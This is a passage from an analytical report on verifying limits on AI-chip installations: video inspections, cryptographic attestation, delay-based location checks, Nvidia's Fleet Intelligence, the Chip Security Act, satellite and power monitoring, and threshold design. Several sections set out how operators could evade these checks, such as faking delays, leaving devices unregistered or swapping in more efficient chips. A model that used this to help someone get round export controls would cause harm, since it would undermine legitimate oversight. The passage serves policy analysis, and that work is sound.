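Site visits are expensive, and host governments can refuse them. Officials could instead inspect by video or, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, make random requests for chips to be brought to an embassy.

A recording made by the inspected company is weak evidence because the company decides what to film and can prepare the scene, as the photos and videos in the Super Micro allegations illustrate. A live call is better if the inspector directs the camera, chooses the racks during the call and asks for a particular server to be switched off and on again. The inspector could also send each chosen chip a new cryptographic challenge and check for the signed response.

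On a live video call, the inspector sees only what the camera operator shows. The call can confirm that a declared server exists and works, but an extra rack could stand just outside the picture, and an undeclared room would never appear. The building on the screen might also not be the declared one. Video is therefore more useful for frequent checks on known equipment between visits than as a replacement for visits.

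If officials ask for a chip to be returned to them, they don't have to rely on what a camera operator shows them. They can examine the chip's package, read its identity and test it with their own equipment. This raises fewer concerns about customers' secrets because officials don't need to enter the building. A short deadline also makes it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time.

The owner bears most of the burden. An eight-chip server can weigh more than 100 kilograms, so the owner would usually have to remove a single module, stop any work that depended on it and risk damaging it in transit. Requests to each site would therefore have to be rare. If an owner had disposed of 40 of its 752 chips, one request a week for a randomly chosen chip would have about a 94 per cent chance of exposing the loss within a year.

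A return request is a weak test for upgrades because it only asks the owner to produce a declared chip. An owner who has added eight undeclared chips can still do that every time. An owner who swapped 40 H100s for stronger chips but kept the old ones would also pass. The request would expose the swap only if the owner had sold or scrapped the originals.

| | Live video inspection | Random return request |
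|---|---|---|
| Dummy server with a copied label | Yes, if it has to run and identify itself | Yes |
| Missing chip | Yes, if the inspector asks for that chip | Yes, if the owner misses the deadline |
| Added server | Only if the camera shows it | No |
| Swapped chip | Yes, if the chip in the rack has to identify itself | Only if the owner no longer has the original |
| Undeclared room | No | No |
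| Main cost | Staff time and a reliable connection | Downtime, transport and possible damage |

### Sites that nobody declared

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that a correct inventory can reveal little about undeclared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. After the war, inspectors discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it in buildings at a site they had been visiting for years.

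An inspector of computers faces the same problem if the right of access covers only the declared rooms. The November 2026 limit helps the inspector in one way, because chips at separate sites count together only if the sites are linked. Suppose an operator declares 752 H100s at one site and secretly uses 100 more at another. If the sites work as one, the total is above the limit, but one end of the link is in the building the inspector is allowed to enter. The cable, the switch settings or a job log with unfamiliar machine addresses could lead the inspector to the second site.

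If the sites are not linked, the 100 hidden chips do not add to the declared total. But a hidden site that exceeds the limit on its own would still break the rule, and it might leave no trace at the declared site. Inspectors would need a lead from another source to know which building to visit.

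## What can chips and networks report about themselves?

A modern AI chip can prove its identity to a distant inspector, and the time it takes to reply can show roughly where it is. The size of the installation is much harder to establish this way. If all 752 H100s that an operator has declared send valid replies, the inspector knows only that the operator has at least 752 chips. To confirm that the operator is below the November 2026 limit, the inspector needs to know that the operator supplies covered companies with no more than 758 chips.

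### How attestation works

Attestation, the cryptographic check that an inspector can run on a chip on site, also works over a network. The secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip should never leave it. The manufacturer also records a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature. A check then has four steps:

1. The verifier, who may be an inspector or the operator of a remote server, sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
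2. The chip computes digital fingerprints of its firmware and some of its settings.
3. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints with its secret key and returns the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the chip's identity and fingerprints with a registry of known chips and approved firmware.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old reply, since a reply recorded last month would contain last month's number.

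Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips support attestation as part of confidential computing, a set of features for running private work on someone else's machine. A valid attestation reply is strong evidence of which chip sent it and good evidence that the chip runs approved firmware, but it covers only the configuration settings that the designers chose to include. An attack like the one on the CMP 170HX mining card might restore disabled circuits while the approved firmware kept running. Unless the reply included the number of working units, an inspector would still need a performance test to find the change.

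The reply also contains nothing about the next server, the total number of chips or the customer using them, and it may not show that a chip is still in its declared position. As with a return request, an operator that had swapped in stronger chips could pass by keeping the old ones, though here it would have to keep them running, for example in another room.

If someone extracts a chip's secret key, another device could reply in its place, and the method fails for that chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say the main security problem for checks of a chip's location is protecting this key. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

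### Measuring distance by delay

A signed reply can also limit how far away a chip could be. In delay-based location verification, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the challenge and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Since it has to travel to the chip and back, the maximum distance is:

maximum distance = round-trip time × (signal speed in fibre ÷ 2)

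Suppose that a chip replies to a landmark in Tokyo after 4 milliseconds:

4 ms × (200 km per ms ÷ 2) = 400 km

The nearest part of China is more than 1,000 kilometres from Tokyo, and a reply from there over fibre would take at least 10 milliseconds, so the chip is outside China. It may be much closer to Tokyo than 400 kilometres, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Signals travel about 50% faster through air than through fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume the chip could be up to 600 kilometres away, which still rules out China.

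The same result would be less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a 4-millisecond reply to a landmark there could come from a chip in either Vietnam or China. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion.

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype already works on H100s. They cite estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per chip each year, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of dollars each chip sells for.

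An owner can weaken the check by adding delay. This can't make a distant chip look near, but it can make the result inconclusive, and a verifier might mistake the slow reply for ordinary network trouble. If a system estimates distance from typical internet delays, a relay over an unusually fast line may make a chip appear closer than it is. A limit based on the speed of light is more robust, but it still depends on timing measurements, which anyone who gained control of a landmark server could falsify.

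The method also misses the period between export and installation, when a chip in a crate or warehouse has no power or network connection and can't reply. Officials could set a deadline for each chip's first reply after delivery. A missed deadline would at least reveal that a shipment had not arrived where it should.

### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia has developed a commercial version of the location check. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had demonstrated it privately and would offer it as an optional software update. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data centres to monitor the "health and inventory" of their chips.

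The software, called Fleet Intelligence, has been optional, but Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced plans to require it of "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

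Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the millions the company has sold. Some sellers are willing to promote it. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

The requirement gives Nvidia a source of information, and Nvidia can enforce the requirement by refusing further sales. But because customers install the software themselves, an operator could hide 100 servers by not installing it on them. Nvidia might notice if it had sold those servers directly, but probably not if they came from several resellers. A regulator would also need Nvidia to share the results.

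### What a location check reveals about an upgrade

A location check can show that registered chips have gathered at one site. Suppose an operator has 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka, about 400 kilometres away. It rents them all to the same Chinese company but runs the sites separately. If all 800 chips later reply to the Tokyo landmark within 2 milliseconds, they are within 200 kilometres of it, so the Osaka chips must have moved. Running all 800 together would take the installation past the limit.

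The chips could still be in two unlinked buildings near Tokyo, so the result would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove a violation. If the operator had instead linked the original sites, the total would be the same, but the location check would have shown nothing unusual because no chip would have moved.

Unregistered chips, foreign chips outside the system, and older US chips without the necessary firmware never reply, so an operator could add 100 of them without changing the results. If the operator added smuggled chips that were in the registry, it could block their replies. But those chips would then be missing from the sites where the registry listed them, so the first clue to an upgrade may come from another data centre.

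Despite these gaps, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. New training methods increasingly allow separate sites to work as one, so any single building reveals less. The chip supply chain is also narrow, so officials can monitor chips from the factory onwards.

### Measuring the size of an installation

To find out whether an installation has grown, an investigator needs to know how its chips connect and what they are doing. Operators already collect much of this information to run their networks and bill their customers, but they can also edit it.

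| Evidence | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Network topology reports | An added server or a link between sites | Operators already use network maps; versions that outsiders could trust are only proposed |
| Link counters | Heavy traffic between supposedly separate sites | Deployed on chips and network equipment, but not secure against the owner |
| Usage meters | Work that the declared chips did not do | Basic counters deployed; secure meters only proposed |
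| Workload records | Jobs on undeclared chips, or a change of use | Logs deployed; classifiers work in cooperative settings; checking by re-running jobs is only proposed |

#### Network topology reports

The software that manages a cluster's network keeps a map of the connected chips and switches. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists this map among the records that cloud providers already hold, and rates monitoring based on those records as currently deployable. The main weakness of such monitoring is that each provider sees only its own equipment.

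A topology map can include chips that don't support attestation. For example, if an operator added a server with eight foreign chips to the same network, the map would show new connections. The operator could delete those entries before handing over the map, or put the server on a separate network. A more secure system could require every switch to sign a list of its connections, so that a server deleted from the map would still appear in the switches' lists.

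A US executive order of October 2023 provides a precedent for reporting rules that combine computing power and network speed. It required reporting on cloud clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with network connections above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers it proof that such reporting is administratively possible, but notes that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if a provider tried to deceive.

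#### Link counters

A topology map shows that a link exists, and a counter shows how much data crosses it. H100s already count the traffic on their links to other chips and to the rest of the server. Routers count traffic entering and leaving a building.

Suppose a 400-gigabit line joins the Tokyo and Osaka sites, and the operator says it carries only backups. At full speed, the line could carry about 4,300 terabytes a day in each direction. If the router's traffic counter recorded 4,000 terabytes every day, backups would be an unlikely explanation unless the sites stored enormous amounts of new data. The investigator could then ask for job logs, because the counter records the volume of traffic but not its purpose.

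Total traffic is a poor way to find a few added chips. Chips that train a model together often send about as much data as they receive, so the totals for the declared chips could balance even if eight undeclared ones were taking part. A record of traffic between each pair of network addresses would be more useful.

#### Usage meters

H100s also have counters for the operations they perform. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest form of metering but the weakest against a dishonest owner. The counters are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging rather than enforcement.

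More secure meters exist only as designs. One by Petrie would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it would create a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip.

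Estimates differ on how soon such meters could be ready. Ansari cites a forecast of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years for the chips to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Retrofitting would avoid waiting for owners to replace their hardware, but inspectors would need access to the chips already in use.

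A trustworthy meter could reveal undeclared chips indirectly. Suppose an operator declares 752 H100s, and its customer records a 30-day training run of 9.2 × 10²³ operations. If the meters on the declared chips total only 7.7 × 10²³, other chips must have done the remaining sixth of the work. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that would have taken about 148 more H100s. A single added server would be much harder to detect, because it would contribute only about 1 per cent of the work, and the customer's figure may not be that precise.

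#### Workload records

An operator can falsely label a task in its job logs, so researchers have built classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures when nobody tried to disguise the work. Accuracy falls when a customer splits a training run between providers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion.

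The classifiers would be less useful for policing the November rule's exemption for recommender systems. Training a recommender is also AI training, so a classifier that separates AI training from other computing would not necessarily distinguish the exempt use from a controlled one.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more thorough method called compute accounting. The data centre records all its chips' activity, and a verifier re-runs some of the declared jobs to check the records. Any chip time the verifier can't account for could have been used for hidden work. In a 30-day month, 752 chips provide 541,440 chip-hours. If the verifier can account for 530,000, the remaining 11,440 equal about 16 chips running all month.

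Compute accounting could reveal a change of use, because the verifier would see the program itself. It would not find undeclared chips, because their hours would be missing from the total. The verifier would also need a computing facility that both sides trusted with sensitive code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

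The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) identifies the Chip Security Act as part of the text. On 9 December the bill was not yet law, and both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

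The version that the House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips abroad. The department could choose location checks through a landmark server, periodic audits at the buyer's site or another method, so delay-based checks are not compulsory. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed US-headquartered companies to certify that they still controlled their chips.

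In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so owners would have time to move equipment. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long.

The committee's version requires a mechanism that can show whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip, but this mechanism would not necessarily reveal an upgrade. An operator could add chips at their approved location until the installation passed the 12-million limit, and every location check would still give the correct result. The defence bill would separately address part of this problem. It would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote.

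### The dispute over privacy and back doors

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, argues that location checks would allow more exports because BIS would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. The group also says the checks would protect privacy and would not enable government surveillance. This privacy claim is plausible for a simple location check, which can reveal a chip's identity and approximate position without revealing what the chip is computing. Job logs and traffic records would be more useful for detecting upgrades, but the claim is less plausible for them.

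The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

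Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. But the H100 prototype and Nvidia's software make Foster's account believable, at least when owners cooperate. They are weaker evidence that the checks would withstand a determined government.

Nvidia's public statements on smuggling have also changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

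Chinese authorities have treated location tracking as a security threat. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its H20 chips. The regulator said that US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions (statement reproduced in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors and argued that building them in would help hackers and hostile governments.

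A chip can confirm its location by signing a reply, without having any way to receive shutdown commands. But a manufacturer that controls the signed firmware could add a shutdown function later, which the owner might find hard to detect. Some enforcement proposals, such as Petrie's licensing scheme, do include disabling chips. The Chinese concern is therefore reasonable as a question about future chips, even though the statement about the H20 relied on unnamed experts. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can inspect the program on their servers, but this doesn't let them inspect the chip's firmware.

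In July 2026, Beijing also denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If distrust of US chips leads more data centres to buy Chinese ones, location checks will cover a smaller share of their equipment.

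## What can be seen from outside the building?

Outside observers can study a data centre without its owner's consent, whatever make of chip it uses. Satellite images, permits, power data and trade records can reveal large construction projects, and sometimes a gap between what a company bought and what it declared. Observers cannot detect the ninety-fifth server in the earlier example this way, because it would raise the installation's power use by only about 1 per cent, and a remote estimate of a data centre's power use can be off by 20 per cent or more.

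### Buildings, cooling and permits

AI data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and most need large outdoor cooling units to remove it. The research group Epoch AI uses this to find and measure data centres around the world. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

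The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the resolution needed to identify these features at about 50 centimetres per pixel. Counting the small fans on an air-cooled chiller takes 30 centimetres or better. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, can show cleared land and new buildings.

According to the political science website Good Authority, the satellite company Planet, whose pictures exposed missile silos in China, claims to photograph all the Earth's land every day. But clouds can hide a site for longer than a day, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars.

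Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power, the power that its servers and other computing equipment use, from the cooling units:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

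Few estimates are that close. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When analysts took the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some buildings also have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment, including a standard Amazon design that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

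Permits fill some of the gaps. US data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, which lists at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. However, plans can change after a permit is issued, backup capacity can be well below the site's peak demand, and some data centres have no permit documents online. Epoch AI compared six sources for a data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

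Estimating the chips from a site's power adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number, type and power use of the chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show the chips, but considers the images good enough to check construction and roughly estimate capacity.

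Neither side claims that images can identify a data centre's customers. The November 2026 limit depends on who uses a data centre and how much of it they use, which Epoch AI often does not know even when its other estimates are good.

### Heat and electricity

Thermal cameras can help to tell a working data centre from an empty one, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, offers thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks these would probably show useful detail, but lists this as a subject for future research. We don't yet know how accurately such images could measure a site's power.

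Electricity records measure power more directly. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, with little variation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and many factories have a similar pattern. Ansari adds that power data alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate.

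A test's false-positive rate matters because there are many candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 sites, investigators would have 100 innocent ones to check. They would also need the utility's cooperation, and an operator that generates its own power would not appear in the utility's records.

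### Trade records and informants

Customs data measure the value of goods that cross a border, usually by month and country. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese government figures showing that in April 2025 Malaysia imported more than $2.74 billion of graphics processors, the category that includes most AI chips. The surge raised suspicions that some of the chips were being sent on to China.

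National totals are far too coarse to reveal one installation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists an alleged diversion of about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, or $25,000 each. At that price:

95 servers: 760 × $25,000 = $19 million, or 0.7 per cent of Malaysia's imports that month

The ninety-fifth server: 8 × $25,000 = $200,000, or less than 0.01 per cent

Records of individual sales can reveal much smaller quantities. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million and formed part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips in trade data that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

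No satellite could have found those 56 chips, which would fit in seven servers. But C4ADS could count only chips that the documents named, so it considers its totals almost certainly too low. A buyer who wanted to hide an upgrade could leave the chip's model out of a public contract or buy through a private company.

A government can demand more detail than it publishes. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Shipment records could show which company received the servers, but not where it later installed them or who rented them.

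An informant could supply those missing facts. An engineer might know about one extra server or a customer's real identity, which no image would show. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that smaller sites have fewer employees and so fewer potential informants.

Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, but a training cluster's most distinctive traffic stays on its internal network. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion, for instance about an underground site, than for searching a country.

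It is hard to know how much these sources miss. In its model of chip smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips have been discovered, with a central estimate of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Investigators may find a scheme only after several shipments, but catching a repeat offender can expose the earlier shipments.

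### One more server

An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the power use of the servers in the earlier example is:

94 servers: 94 × 10 = 940 kilowatts

95 servers: 95 × 10 = 950 kilowatts

The increase is 1.1 per cent. If slightly more work from customers raised the average draw of the original 94 servers from 8 to 8.1 kilowatts, the total would rise by almost the same amount.

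Weather can change a site's power draw by more than one server does, because cooling takes more power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes that a large cloud company's data centre draws 1.2 times its IT power at peak, while Google's sites averaged 1.09 times over 2025. For 940 kilowatts of IT power, those ratios give totals of 1,128 and 1,025 kilowatts, a difference of 103 kilowatts, or about nine servers with their cooling. Both ratios come from much larger sites, and the first is only a default assumption, but they show that a hot week could easily hide the power draw of one server.

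Remote estimates are less precise still. Applying Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 to an estimate of 940 kilowatts gives this range:

940 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 671 kilowatts, or 67 servers

940 × 1.4 = 1,316 kilowatts, or 131 servers

The true figure would fall outside even that range about one time in five. The error could well be greater for a site this small, because Epoch AI developed its method for much bigger sites.

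Comparing two images of the same site avoids some of this error, because an observer only has to notice new equipment. But cooling comes in large units. Koopmanschap and Barten describe air-cooled chillers rated at a few hundred tons each. A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, so one 300-ton chiller can remove about 1,050 kilowatts, enough for all 95 servers. The operator could add about ten more servers before needing another chiller.

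### More computing on the same power

An operator can also pass the limit without using more power, by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Nvidia's B200, which followed the H100 and H200, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second on dense matrices, which gives a TPP of 36,000. Nvidia lists a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for its eight-chip B200 server, 10.2 for the H100 version and 6.5 for the A100 version. The TPP per kilowatt is:

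A100 server: (8 × 4,992) ÷ 6.5 ≈ 6,100

H100 server: (8 × 15,824) ÷ 10.2 ≈ 12,400

B200 server: (8 × 36,000) ÷ 14.3 ≈ 20,100

Suppose that an operator rents 147 A100 servers to Chinese companies and replaces them with 67 B200 servers:

Before: 147 × 6.5 ≈ 956 kilowatts, 5,870,592 TPP

After: 67 × 14.3 ≈ 958 kilowatts, 19,296,000 TPP

The upgrade raises the installation's performance from less than half the limit to about 60 per cent above it, but adds only 2 kilowatts to its maximum power and cuts the number of servers by more than half. The electricity bill would look normal, and the operator could keep the same substation and probably most of the cooling plant. Purchase records would be the best outside evidence, since the operator had to obtain 536 new chips.

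The same trend is visible at a real site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the data centre had the computing power of 199,000 H100s in September 2026, using 237 megawatts of IT power. It projects the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028:

2026: 199,000 ÷ 237 ≈ 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt

2028: 904,000 ÷ 395 ≈ 2,290 H100-equivalents per megawatt

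Computing power would rise 4.5 times while electricity use rose only 1.7 times. An analyst who knew the site's electricity use but assumed it still had the old chips would underestimate its computing power in 2028 by almost two-thirds.

A fixed TPP limit also becomes harder to check from outside as chips improve, because the same performance takes less power. At Nvidia's maximum power ratings, an installation just over the limit draws about 970 kilowatts with H100 servers but only about 600 with B200 servers.

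### Where outside observation works

Images are much better at detecting large expansions. In Memphis, Tennessee, local officials had offered Elon Musk's company xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extras, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Adding undeclared equipment beyond a legal limit is close to a covert upgrade, except that turbines stand outdoors, where anyone can count them.

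New power connections can give early warning because they show that an operator expects to need much more power, often months before the chips are running. For example, an image of Colossus showed a substation about the same size as one the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts, which suggested a similar capacity. The utility's announcement confirmed that it planned to supply another 150 megawatts.

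Construction takes even longer, usually 18 to 30 months from concept to opening according to the Federation of American Scientists, so observers have many chances to photograph a new site. They can also use the images to check the owner's claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Images show that the foundations were unfinished that month and that the steelwork was still only nearing completion in August.

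Observers sometimes discover sites by chance. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio, Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. None of these was secret, and a state trying to hide a site would take more care. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Comparing purchases with an inventory can reveal a discrepancy at any kind of site. According to figures that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 might be in storage, in an undeclared data centre or in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Inspectors can still use the gap to decide what to ask for. The gap is more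 than 60 times the number of H100s needed to exceed the November limit. A discrepancy of a few servers would be much harder to distinguish from spare parts and clerical errors.

### The smallest cluster that outsiders could find

Proposals for international agreements on AI face a harder version of this problem, because a government might build a secret cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight such proposals and estimated that the smallest hidden site investigators could find would have about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, which draw about 10 megawatts.

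| Size in H100s | Power | Usual outdoor cooling | Buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small units beside a 12-metre container | Many ordinary commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd. An installation at the November limit has 759 H100s and is less than a tenth the size of that data centre, so its cooling would not stand out.

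The 10-megawatt figure relies heavily on one image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious. It considers satellite images best suited to data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and doubts that analysts could reliably find even these without knowing where to look. The two assessments differ partly because Clymer's classifier had to recognise a data centre in a given image, whereas an analyst searching a whole country must first pick the right building out of millions.

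Some proposed agreements would require finding much smaller clusters. A 2025 draft treaty would require monitoring groups of 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. Another proposal would require a licence for systems above 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s at 16-bit speed) and ban those above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s). By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, outside observers might be able to enforce the ban but not the licence requirement.

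All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with deliberate concealment, even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection, though hiding the largest would be difficult. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful about satellite and infrared images if inspectors can then visit suspect sites, but they expect data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden to be hard to detect this way. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites on the scale needed to train leading models.

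Chip production also puts a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips over searching for buildings, although a million chips would be enough for more than a thousand installations at the November limit.

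## Can thresholds be set so that upgrades matter less?

A regulator can make upgrades matter less by changing what the threshold measures. If the threshold applies to the largest system a buyer could build, for example, officials don't have to notice when an owner fills the empty slots. However, more buyers then need licences, including many who would never have expanded their systems.

### Four designs for one data centre

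Suppose that an operator in Japan rents all its computing power to one Chinese company. It orders 60 eight-chip H100 servers in the first year, 20 in the second and 20 in the third. Its building has power and cooling for 160:

First order: 60 servers, 7,595,520 TPP

Second order: 80 servers, 10,127,360 TPP

Third order: 100 servers, 12,659,200 TPP

Full building: 160 servers, 20,254,720 TPP

Officials want to control installations above 12,000,000 TPP, the limit of November 2026. They could set the threshold in four ways.

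A limit on installed performance applies to the equipment running now. The operator needs no licence until the ninety-fifth server arrives with the third order. This kind of limit burdens honest buyers least, but officials have to detect one additional server two years after the first delivery.

A limit on attainable performance applies to the largest configuration the buyer could reach. GAO illustrated this in December 2000 with a computer that has four processor slots but ships with one processor. Officials would rate it as a four-processor machine, because the buyer could easily fill the other slots. In the data-centre example, the operator would need a licence for its first order. Officials would have to establish the building's capacity at the time of sale and then watch for new buildings or links to other sites.

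A data centre, however, has no fixed number of slots. The power for 160 H100 servers, about 1,632 kilowatts, could instead run 114 of Nvidia's newer B200 servers, with a total of 32,832,000 TPP. Critics told GAO that owners could install next-generation chips. They also doubted that officials could calculate attainable performance consistently.

A safety margin puts the threshold below the level of concern, so that a small undetected upgrade does no harm. Its width should depend on how accurately officials can measure. If they can count servers on site, a margin of one or two servers is enough. If they rely on remote power estimates, which are often wrong by a factor of up to 1.4, they need much more:

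12,000,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 8,570,000 TPP

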